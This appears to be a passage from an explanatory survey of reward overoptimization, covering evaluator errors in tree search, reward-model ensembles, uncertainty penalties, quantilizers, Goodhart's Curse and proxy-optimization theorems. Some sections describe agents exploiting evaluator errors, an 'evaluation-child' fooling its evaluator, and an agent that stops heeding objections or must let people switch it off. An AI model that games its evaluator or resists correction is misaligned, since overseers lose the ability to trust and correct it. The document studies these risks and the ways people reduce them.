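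Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. This gave the final reward model four times as much data as the first, and more data reduces overoptimization by itself. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, so the improvement came partly from using comparisons of answers that the optimized language model was writing.

Restarting each round of language model training from the original model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest model instead, its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Although the reward model had improved, the language model had already learned to exploit the earlier version. Its answers had also become less varied, so training had fewer alternatives to reinforce.

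Overrated and underrated answers probably differ in the same way as actions A and B. A language model writes more of the answers that its reward model overrates, so people soon see them and mark them down. It stops writing the answers that its reward model underrates, so nobody compares them with other answers. Restarting from the original model gives those answers another chance to appear. Wolf and colleagues didn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

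### Teaching a language model from game searches

Molfetta and colleagues used results from game searches to train language models in general reasoning. They first trained programs to play four board games, then recorded a 50-simulation search's preferred moves, the main alternatives and the likely replies. They replayed each record's moves under the rules of the game and discarded any record that didn't match.

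Training on search results raised a 4-billion-parameter language model's average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate in games it hadn't trained on from 15% to 45%. A control model that learned from a simple rule-based player instead of a search reached 33.9% in mathematics and won 35% of its games, so most of the improvement didn't depend on search. A Llama model had identical game results whether it learned from the search or the rule-based player.

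Replaying the moves catches illegal moves and false claims about how a line of play ends. It doesn't show that the search chose the best move or that its value estimates were correct for lines that stopped before the end of the game. The game programs had learned from self-play, but they stayed fixed while the language model trained, so any remaining errors could enter the language model's training data. The experiment measured the language model's gains and didn't test whether the game programs' evaluators became more accurate.

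### What favours correction

Training on search results is most likely to correct an evaluator's errors when the training targets include real outcomes, the data cover a wide range of states, and the evaluator is retrained on what the latest search selects. The Atari agents that trained with search from the start met all three conditions to some degree, because they visited states they had overrated and observed the actual rewards.

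The conditions can conflict. Random moves widen coverage, but they also make a game's result a worse guide to how the finished program will play. Starting games from varied positions avoids much of this problem, because the program can play normally from there. Retraining only on the latest selections discards evidence about earlier mistakes, which may be one reason pooling the data worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

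Applying the rules of a game gives real results with almost no effort, but each result for a reward model requires a human judgement, so developers have to choose which answers people will compare. The highest-scoring answers take priority because errors there affect what the system returns. But developers also need judgements on some low-scoring answers to find good ones that the reward model has underrated.

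## How can an agent limit the damage without giving up search?

Searching less could keep an agent from finding the evaluator's errors, but the agent would also find fewer good options. Other methods keep the search and change how the agent uses the scores. Some, such as shrinkage, the BCTS correction and taking the minimum over ten value functions, lower the scores of uncertain options. Others select less strictly by score, or use part of the budget to check the leading candidates.

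### Uncertainty in a search tree

In ordinary MCTS, a move's average score gives no sign of whether the positions behind it resemble the evaluator's training data. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, add a second number to each estimate, a variance that is larger where the network has had less data. The search carries this variance up the tree along with the score:

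variance at a state = variance of the reward + γ² × variance at the next state

For each move, the search then averages the standard deviations from all the simulations that passed through it. Two simulations with standard deviations of 1 and 3 average to 2. If their errors were independent, the average of the two scores would have a standard deviation of only 1.58. But the same network scored both leaves, so their errors may be related. Oren and colleagues therefore use the higher figure, which is an upper limit however the errors are related.

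When the search compares moves, it adds β times this standard deviation σ to each average score. Suppose one move has an average of 0.5 and a σ of 0.1, and another has an average of 0.6 and a σ of 0.4. With β at 1, the moves score 0.6 and 1.0, so the search favours the second, more uncertain move. With β at −1, they score 0.4 and 0.2, so it favours the first, more familiar one.

Oren and colleagues suggest negative values of β for avoiding uncertain states, but they tested only positive values, which make the agent seek those states. Seeking them helps during training, because visiting an overrated or underrated state can correct its estimate. In one test, the agent wrote programs in Subleq, a language with a single instruction, and got a reward only for a correct program. The new search needed far fewer attempts than AlphaZero's usual search to find a program that copies its input. In a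 second test, it learned faster than an agent that had similar uncertainty estimates but didn't carry them through the tree. These results show that a tree can carry useful information about uncertainty, but not that avoiding uncertain states would protect a search from overrated leaves.

### Ensembles of reward models

Disagreement among several reward models is a common measure of uncertainty about a language model's answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to two invented answers.

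| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 6, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The mean selects B because of one very high score, while the other two rules select A.

The experiment used a gold reward model in place of people and selected from up to 12,500 answers. In one version, the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. The gold score never fell as the number of answers grew with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the mean when some labels were wrong. All three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Increasing the ensemble from three reward models to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

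Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with real human comparisons. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times and made five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two of the largest each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed 60% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs and 43% if they came from the same run.

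Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run. With 64 summaries to choose from, a single reward model's choice beat an unselected summary 85.3% of the time. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs to 90.0%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may have inflated all three figures, but a language model that had not seen those comparisons also preferred the five-run ensemble's choices.

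Even the varied ensembles failed when reinforcement learning optimized against them. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant answers in the human comparisons but roughly 50% of the answers after training, and summaries doubled in length. All the ensemble members gave these features high scores, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

Taking the minimum also requires the models to score on a common scale. If one model added 5 to every score, its scores might never be the lowest and so would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

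Five full reward models take five times as much computation as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead puts three output layers on one shared network, which performed about as well as three separate models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), other designs save computation by training small add-on modules or averaging the parameters of several models. But the models in these designs usually share their pretraining, which results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest is a major source of shared errors.

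### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use a single reward model to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a small network to reproduce the activity in one of the reward model's layers on typical answers. The network tends to make larger errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from each answer's score and selects the answer with the highest result.

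Their test used a language model with 3 billion parameters and OASST, the weakest of the four reward models in the earlier best-of-n experiment. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, the grade-school problems. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table shows accuracy in percent at the best number of answers and at 512, the largest number tested.

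| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH, best | MATH, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

Combining the reward model's score with the penalty worked best on GSM8K and removed most of the decline. On the two harder sets, it worked better to ignore the reward model and use the penalty alone, which selects the most typical answer. The reward model's scores made selection worse on those sets, and the penalty offset only part of that harm.

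Some of the penalty's benefit may come from detecting formatting mistakes, which a few lines of ordinary code could catch. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 even though it ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty also raised a short, correct answer to another question from 976th to first.

### Choosing less strictly

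Soft best-of-n picks an answer at random, giving higher-scoring answers a better chance. An answer with score rᵢ has probability

exp(λrᵢ) / Σ exp(λrⱼ)

where the sum covers all the candidates. With λ at 0, every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For three answers that score 1, 2 and 4, the top answer has an 84% chance when λ is 1 and a 63% chance when λ is 0.5.

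In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues find the best setting from a sample of answers with known true values. As before, let Q(u) be the average true value at score percentile u. For ordinary best-of-n, the derivative of the expected true value is zero at the peak:

∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The HedgeTune program solves this equation for n. For soft best-of-n, the corresponding condition is that the score and the true value have zero covariance among the answers the rule selects. Raising λ helps as long as the higher-scoring answers in that group are still better on average.

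The true value has at most one turning point if Q itself changes direction at most once, which may often be true. The paper's claim that this holds whatever Q looks like is too strong. Suppose answers are correct if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then right 40% of the time with one answer, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000. When Q changes direction more than once, a program that finds one turning point could miss a better setting.

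In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the score misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ chose answers with a true value about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n did. When they used trained reward models, tuning λ reached the peak without the later decline. If a reward model's scores were misleading throughout, the best λ was zero, which means choosing an answer at random.

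Tuning requires true values for some answers, especially the highest-scoring ones. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of answers affects about one answer in a random sample of 1,000, so the sample would provide little evidence of it. Tuning also produces a single setting for all prompts, which will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which limits the damage even when nobody knows where the evaluator is wrong. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

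Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer removes everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Its probability for an action in the top fraction is D(a)/q, and for any other action it is 0. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) No action's probability can therefore exceed D(a)/q. If action a has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

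expected cost = Σ (quantilizer's probability of a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The last sum is the expected cost of acting directly from the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times as large.

When q is 0.01, the quantilizer chooses at random from the top-scoring 1% of trusted actions, so it can make an accident at most 100 times as likely. Suppose one trusted action in 100,000 causes an accident and the evaluator gives that action the highest score. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action causes the accident every time, while the quantilizer causes it on average once in 1,000 choices. But if one trusted action in 50 causes an accident, the limit is 100 × 2%, or 200%, which guarantees nothing because every action in the top 1% could be harmful.

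No other rule can guarantee a tighter limit on expected harm than the quantilizer for the same expected score. The hidden harm might come entirely from one action, so a rule that always keeps expected harm within 100 times that of the trusted distribution can't make any action more than 100 times as likely as it is under that distribution. Within that limit, a rule gets the highest expected score by making the top-scoring actions 100 times as likely until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does. The post *when to use quantilization* adds that there is no limit on the harm if a rule can take actions that the trusted distribution never takes.

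Best-of-n comes close to a quantilizer. Best-of-100, like a quantilizer with q at 0.01, can make an outcome at most 100 times as likely as it is under the original model, so it can't make serious harm common if the original model causes it very rarely. Its choice is at the 99.0th percentile on average, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n almost as good and simpler.

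The guarantee weakens when an agent makes a series of decisions. If it quantilizes each of three moves with q at 0.01, a harmful sequence can become a million (100³) times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Ranking complete plans instead keeps the factor at 100 but requires a large supply of trusted plans. MIRI acknowledges the problem with repeated decisions and notes that the method depends heavily on the choice of trusted distribution. Quantilizing also limits how often the agent takes exceptionally good actions. If an excellent action appears once in a million choices under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000.

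### Checking the leading candidates

An agent can also use some of its budget to get better information, such as a second score for the option that scored highest. As with the two-estimate remedy described earlier, the second score has no selection bias if its errors average zero and are independent of the first score's errors, because the second score's errors then don't affect which option is chosen.

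A second evaluator trained on the same data usually has errors that are not independent of the first evaluator's. If the two errors are normal with equal spread and correlation ρ, the second error averages ρ times the first. When an agent picks the option the first evaluator scores highest out of 100 equally good ones, that score is on average 2.51 standard deviations too high. With a correlation of 0.5, the second evaluator's score for the same option is still 1.25 standard deviations too high on average.

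Eisenstein and colleagues measured this with their largest reward models. They had other models score the summary that one model ranked highest.

| Model that scores the winner | 1 summary | 4 summaries | 16 summaries | 64 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 1.78 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Another from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 1.66 | 2.26 | 2.63 |
| One from a different pretraining run | 0.67 | 1.51 | 2.02 | 2.35 |

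Rescoring the top-scoring of 64 summaries with a model from a different run lowered its score by 0.53, while rescoring it with a model from the same run lowered it by only 0.25. The original score could have been too high by more than 0.53, because even the models from different runs learned from the same human comparisons.

Rescoring only the winner corrects its estimated value but doesn't change which option the agent chooses. To choose better, the agent has to check several candidates. The warehouse robot that compared one familiar route worth 1 with 20 unfamiliar routes worth 0 chose wrongly 97% of the time. If it could find out the real values of its five highest-scoring routes before choosing, it would choose correctly 80% of the time, because that is how often the familiar route is among those five.

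Checking the true values of a few top options can help more than searching further, even when the errors all have the same typical size. In the earlier example, where true values and errors both had a variance of 1, the option chosen from 100 had an average true value of 1.77, and searching 1,000 options raised this to 2.29. Checking the top ten of 100 options and choosing the best gives about 2.4. Ten checks therefore improve the choice more than 900 extra options do, and they use fewer resources whenever one check takes less than 90 times the resources of searching one option.

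If the checks are noisy, choosing the candidate with the best second score reintroduces the optimizer's curse, and the agent needs a third score for an unbiased forecast. Checking only the top-scoring candidates misses good options that the first evaluator underrated. Some plans have no practical check, because the agent can learn the real outcome only by carrying them out.

### The price of caution

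Penalties work best if the uncertainty estimate is accurate where the evaluator has the least data, which is also where uncertainty is hardest to estimate. The members of an ensemble can all agree on the same wrong answer there. Oren and colleagues didn't rely on their learned variance for unfamiliar states, and used a separate measure of novelty to limit it. In the caution experiments, predictors with about half the error on typical answers led to slightly lower accuracy at 512 answers (78–80%, versus 81–82%). Yu, Wu and Block explain that a predictor can become so good at reproducing the reward model's features that it also succeeds on unfamiliar answers and stops flagging them.

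Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers may overrate an ordinary long answer, and a penalty for unfamiliarity won't correct this. The same penalty greatly lowers the score of a correct answer that uses an unusual method.

Suppose the warehouse robot knows that one route is worth 1. After shrinkage, it has a fair estimate of 3 for a new route, with a standard deviation of 2. The new route is better by 2 points on average and has only a 16% chance of being worse. A penalty of one and a half standard deviations lowers its score to 0, so the robot stays with the old route and doesn't collect the data that would remove the penalty. This caution makes sense if a bad route could wreck the robot, but not if the worst outcome is a wasted trip.

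The right amount of caution depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on the evaluator. On GSM8K, Yu, Wu and Block got the best accuracy at 512 answers when the penalty had 80% of the weight and the reward model 20%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty alone beat the combination they tested. A developer needs some true values, not just the scores, to tell which case applies. An agent can use the same uncertainty estimate to pick uncertain options to check and to avoid them when it has to act without checking.

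## What follows for agents that choose plans by a learned estimate of value?

The programs described so far play games, control simulated bodies or answer questions, so an overrated option usually leads to a lost game or a wrong answer. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry about the same error in an agent that can act widely in the world. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains this worry and takes its title from a term coined by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose people build an agent that maximizes a score U, hoping that U matches their true values V. Plans with a very high U are unusually likely to be plans whose U exceeds their V, so a powerful search for a high U tends to find them, even if the agent has no wish to deceive.

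Arbital gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about 90% of the time. According to Arbital, the problem is likely to get worse as agents become more capable, because a stronger agent searches more plans and can find smaller flaws in the estimates.

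The argument depends on several premises:

1. The agent takes the plan with the highest score. A quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of trusted plans, doesn't do this.
2. Some bad plans score higher than every good one. Errors that don't depend on true value bring the choice back to an average plan at worst, so the errors have to favour bad plans, for instance because those plans have noisier scores or are unlike anything in the training data.
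3. The search is wide enough to reach those plans.
4. The evaluator doesn't improve enough to keep up with the planner.
5. The chosen plan does serious harm instead of just wasting effort.

Arbital acknowledges that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions. It also gives a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant, in which score and true value are positively correlated and jointly normal, so the option with the highest score is the best choice and probably has a very high true value. Later theorems on unequal and heavy-tailed errors supply some of the missing conditions, but they don't show how a real evaluator errs on plans unlike any in its training data.

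### Wanting a high score

Some alignment researchers argue that the mistake is giving an agent the goal of getting high evaluations. They imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard at school, and two versions of the son. "Evaluation-child" wants to do whatever she would judge to be hard work, while "value-child" wants to work hard.

If evaluation-child is clever enough, his best plan is the one that would impress his mother most, which may be a trick. Value-child also compares plans and sometimes misjudges them. He might reject the best of three projects because he was in a bad mood when he considered it. But he gains nothing by fooling himself, and if he expects a line of thought to mislead him, he has reason to avoid it. His values influence which plans he thinks of, so he doesn't have to grade every possible plan correctly.

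Some uses of scoring avoid this problem. Developers can reward an agent during training without making reward its goal, and an agent can compare a handful of plans without searching for the one its evaluator most overestimates. An evaluator that approves only a short list of plans that people already understand is also safe.

Critics reply that somebody still has to give value-child his values. If developers train an agent to make diamonds and accidentally reward it for pictures of diamonds, it may come to value the pictures and pursue them very competently. Defenders of the distinction answer that values can be somewhat wrong and still work. One student may care a little more about grades and another about learning, but both will probably do well at school. This answer is convincing for small differences in emphasis, but less so for an agent that values the wrong thing.

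The distinction between the two children can also become less clear. An agent that values diamonds will look for cheaper ways to make them, some of which will add impurities. Its search may then favour objects that barely fit its own concept of a diamond, much as another agent's search favours errors in an evaluator.

Good motives also can't stop selection from favouring overrated plans. The tree search that failed on Atari wasn't trying to exploit errors in its value function, but it still favoured overrated leaves. Value-child would face the same problem if he compared many plans using noisy estimates. Motives matter more for an agent that understands its evaluator well enough to mislead it, but the argument for this rests on thought experiments.

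### A score that leaves something out

An evaluator without any noise can still cause harm if it ignores something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this in a model with four main assumptions:

- People value every one of L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
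- Resources are limited. A cost function rises with every attribute, and only states below a certain cost are possible.
- The score rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L.
- The agent keeps changing the world until the score is as close as possible to its maximum.

The true value, the cost and the score must also change continuously. Under these assumptions, if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest level. Otherwise the agent could reduce a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the score includes.

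Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path, with zero as the lowest level of each attribute.

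| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the agent increases the true value, partly by using spare resources. Later it takes resources from diversity and well-being, and true value falls by nearly 2 points while the score rises by its last 0.1 points.

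Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem describes when the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires that, for every level of true value u, the states that are worth at least u and allowed by the cost function form a compact set when the attributes' lower limits are ignored. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either too costly or worth less than u. Optimizing any incomplete score then eventually brings the true value down to u or below, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough. They also proved the converse, that this guarantee fails without compactness.

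The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a lower limit can stop the damage early. In Neth's example, an agent starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty and ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, a slight improvement overall. The condition is too strong because it rules out any measure of true value that has a lower limit, even though optimizing an incomplete score can clearly do harm under such a measure.

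Neth proposes a different condition. At least one missing attribute must start above its lowest level, and every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level must be worse than the starting state. The recommender example meets this condition because the total starts at 18 and can't exceed 17.3 without diversity. Fully optimizing the score must therefore leave people worse off than doing nothing. Neither Neth's result nor the original theorem shows how soon the decline begins, so an agent that stops early might do only good.

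A learned evaluator rarely omits an attribute as completely as in this example, but a small error can be enough to mislead an agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a goal worth M through an intermediate state, then has to wait a long time before it can try again. The intermediate state is useful only as a route to the goal, but the score wrongly adds a reward of M/20 for each step spent there. The score is otherwise correct. Suppose M is 100 and each attempt takes 50 steps, including the wait. According to the score, pursuing the goal earns about 2 points per step, while staying at the intermediate state earns 5, so the agent stays there and never reaches the goal.

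### Can the agent allow for its own errors?

An agent that knows its estimates are unreliable can discount them with shrinkage or ensemble penalties, but Arbital argues that a wide search will also find errors in the discount. In the example with ten actions, suppose the agent wrongly believes that every estimate has the same error of $2. Shrinkage then lowers all the high scores by the same proportion, so the agent still usually picks a losing action.

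Arbital adds that learning can remove the protection. Suppose developers define human values by a formula, T, and the agent has to work out what T recommends. While it is unsure, it has a reason to listen when people object. Once it is certain about T, it learns nothing new from their objections, even if the developers chose the wrong formula. In Arbital's example, T turns out to recommend giving people heroin, because the formula equates human values with whatever human brains want most.

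These arguments show that discounting can't guarantee safety, but it can still reduce errors, as it did in the experiments on cautious best-of-n. *E-valuator* (2025) notes that developers who use a verifier's scores to flag an agent's failing attempts usually have no guarantee about how often the flags will be wrong, and it provides one through a series of statistical tests. Such a guarantee would probably weaken if the agent started choosing actions for their high scores, because its attempts would no longer resemble those used to set up the tests.

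Jeremy Gillen, formerly of MIRI, made a case in 2023 for softer optimization, in which the evaluator's measured reliability determines how strictly the agent selects by score. A simple version uses a quantilizer. Suppose that tests on trusted plans put the evaluator's average error at ε. A quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q can multiply this error by at most 1/q, so the average error of its choices is at most

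ε/q

If ε is 0.01 and developers will accept an average error of 0.2, they can set q to 0.05. Halving the evaluator's error would let them halve q. Gillen's version uses more detailed estimates of uncertainty and sometimes avoids the highest-scoring plans because the estimates for those plans are too noisy.

The tests cover only plans like the trusted ones, so they give no information about plans that the trusted distribution never includes. Until the agent's evaluator is very accurate, the method also makes the agent less useful, which could tempt developers to bypass the method. Gillen has since said that most of these posts from before mid-2023 don't represent current views on how difficult alignment is. A later post, *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), likens the strange solutions a planner finds to overfitting and suggests that the same remedies could help. This idea is close to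 the earlier work on restricting planners.

### How widely do current agents search?

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge distinguishes agents by when they optimize. A direct optimizer, such as MCTS, searches for an answer when it meets a new situation. An amortized optimizer learns during training to go straight from a situation to an answer. Training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over many later answers, each of which takes very little.

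With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the highest-scoring plan, however strange, whereas an amortized optimizer gets better at reproducing the range of solutions in its training data. Millidge therefore expects amortized agents to stay closer to their previous behaviour and to be safer overall. They can still generalize badly, and a network trained to give answers directly might learn to search internally.

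The argument against maximizing a score applies most directly to direct optimizers. But an amortized agent can learn an evaluator's mistakes in training and then repeat them without comparing any plans. For example, reinforcement learning made language models write far more lists and longer summaries.

AlphaGo was a hybrid in which learned networks guided a direct search. Millidge predicted that advanced AI would also be a hybrid, with most of the work amortized, and the language-model agents in recent experiments fit that description. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a learned policy proposes several actions for an agent with a simulated or physical body. A trained verifier scores each action several times, and the agent takes the action with the highest average score.

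Bhandari and colleagues tested agents that also select among proposed actions at every turn. With selection, the agents finished tasks in fewer turns and were less likely to get stuck repeating failed commands. The method needs much more computation, and Bhandari and colleagues call it more of a thought experiment than a practical approach.

An agent that draws its proposals from a learned policy can't choose a plan that the policy never generates. But this restriction weakens over a long task, as it does for a quantilizer. If the agent picks one of four complete attempts, no attempt becomes more than four times as likely as it was under the policy alone, and the KL divergence is at most 0.64 nats. If it picks one of four actions at each of 30 turns, a sequence can become up to 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, times as likely, and the divergence can reach 19 nats, nearly twice that of the largest gold-model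 experiment. The number of candidates per turn can therefore greatly understate how much an agent has optimized, although the real figures would be much lower than these limits if the four actions were often nearly identical.

Bhandari and colleagues note that an agent working on a user's computer can't easily make several complete attempts and choose among them, because each attempt would change the same machine. Choosing at every turn avoids this problem.

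### Agents that judge their own attempts

Choosing among complete attempts can work well when the judge is good. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on detailed records of agents' failures. The table shows how often the attempts selected by each of three judges succeeded on two sets of computing tasks. All three judges chose from the same attempts.

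| Judge | Terminal tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 81.8% and 75.6% of these tasks in single attempts. The small verifier therefore improved on a much larger model, mostly on the terminal tasks, which supplied most of the verifier's training data.

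Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillTV-Bench* that other judges were much less reliable. They asked language models whether each of 203 attempts by agents had succeeded, without showing them the real test results. The last judge in the table below could inspect the agent's files and followed a written guide to checking the agent's work. The percentages are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

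| Judge | Successful attempts it accepted | Failed attempts it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools and a refined guide | 72% | 46% |

GPT-5.2 accepted failed attempts slightly more often than successful ones. When it chose among ten attempts, the success rate was slightly lower than for a single attempt. With a majority vote of judges, or a judge that had tools but no guide, the success rate peaked at five attempts and then fell. With the refined guide, the success rate rose from 22.9% for one attempt to 45.5% for ten.

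If the argument is right, a weak evaluator should produce declines like these, but the evidence for them is limited. The 203 attempts came from only 14 tasks, so choosing a different attempt on one task could change the success rate by about seven percentage points. The benchmark also left out tasks on which every attempt had succeeded or every attempt had failed, which makes the choice of attempt matter more than it would in ordinary use.

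*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of research agents and found that they were less accurate at picking the best of several candidates than at comparing two. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a judge must rank the best candidate above every alternative. If it is right in 90% of comparisons and its errors are independent, it does this 66% of the time with four alternatives and 48% of the time with seven. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that larger sets contain more misleading candidates.

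A low success rate can mean that the judge chose badly or that the agent made no successful attempt. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) separates these causes in coding, robotics and medical tasks by comparing its judge with an ideal one that always picks a successful attempt if there is one.

In all of these experiments, researchers can check the judges' choices against reliable answers, and the agents choose from fairly small sets. The argument about very capable planners extrapolates to much wider searches and to plans whose effects people can't easily check. It also assumes that some of those plans would do great harm. Existing experiments make it plausible that agents would select overrated plans, but they give little information about how severe the consequences would be.

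### Can the evaluator keep up with the planner?

A stronger planner may come with a stronger evaluator, because the same advances can improve both. Han and colleagues improved their judge without retraining it. They had a language model rewrite the judge's guide based on the judge's mistakes on other tasks, and kept only changes that helped on a fixed set of test cases. The judge was 14.8 percentage points more accurate with the refined guide than with no guide, but it still accepted nearly half of the failed attempts.

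Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how changing the score can prevent the loss in their model. At regular intervals, people check the state of the world and either give the agent a new score or switch it off. The score should include the attributes that currently add the most true value per unit of resources. In the recommender example, it should include revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and people should then switch the agent off.

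The guarantee holds only if the agent uses resources without waste and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. People would therefore need to intervene more often with a faster planner. If the agent can also keep constant every attribute that the current score leaves out, regularly changing the score leads to the best possible state.

Neth objects that people would have to measure the attributes they left out because they were hard to measure. A less demanding rule is to stop the agent whenever the true value starts to fall, and then look for a better score. People then only need to know whether the true value is rising or falling. But they have to notice a fall before it does lasting damage, and the agent has to let them switch it off.
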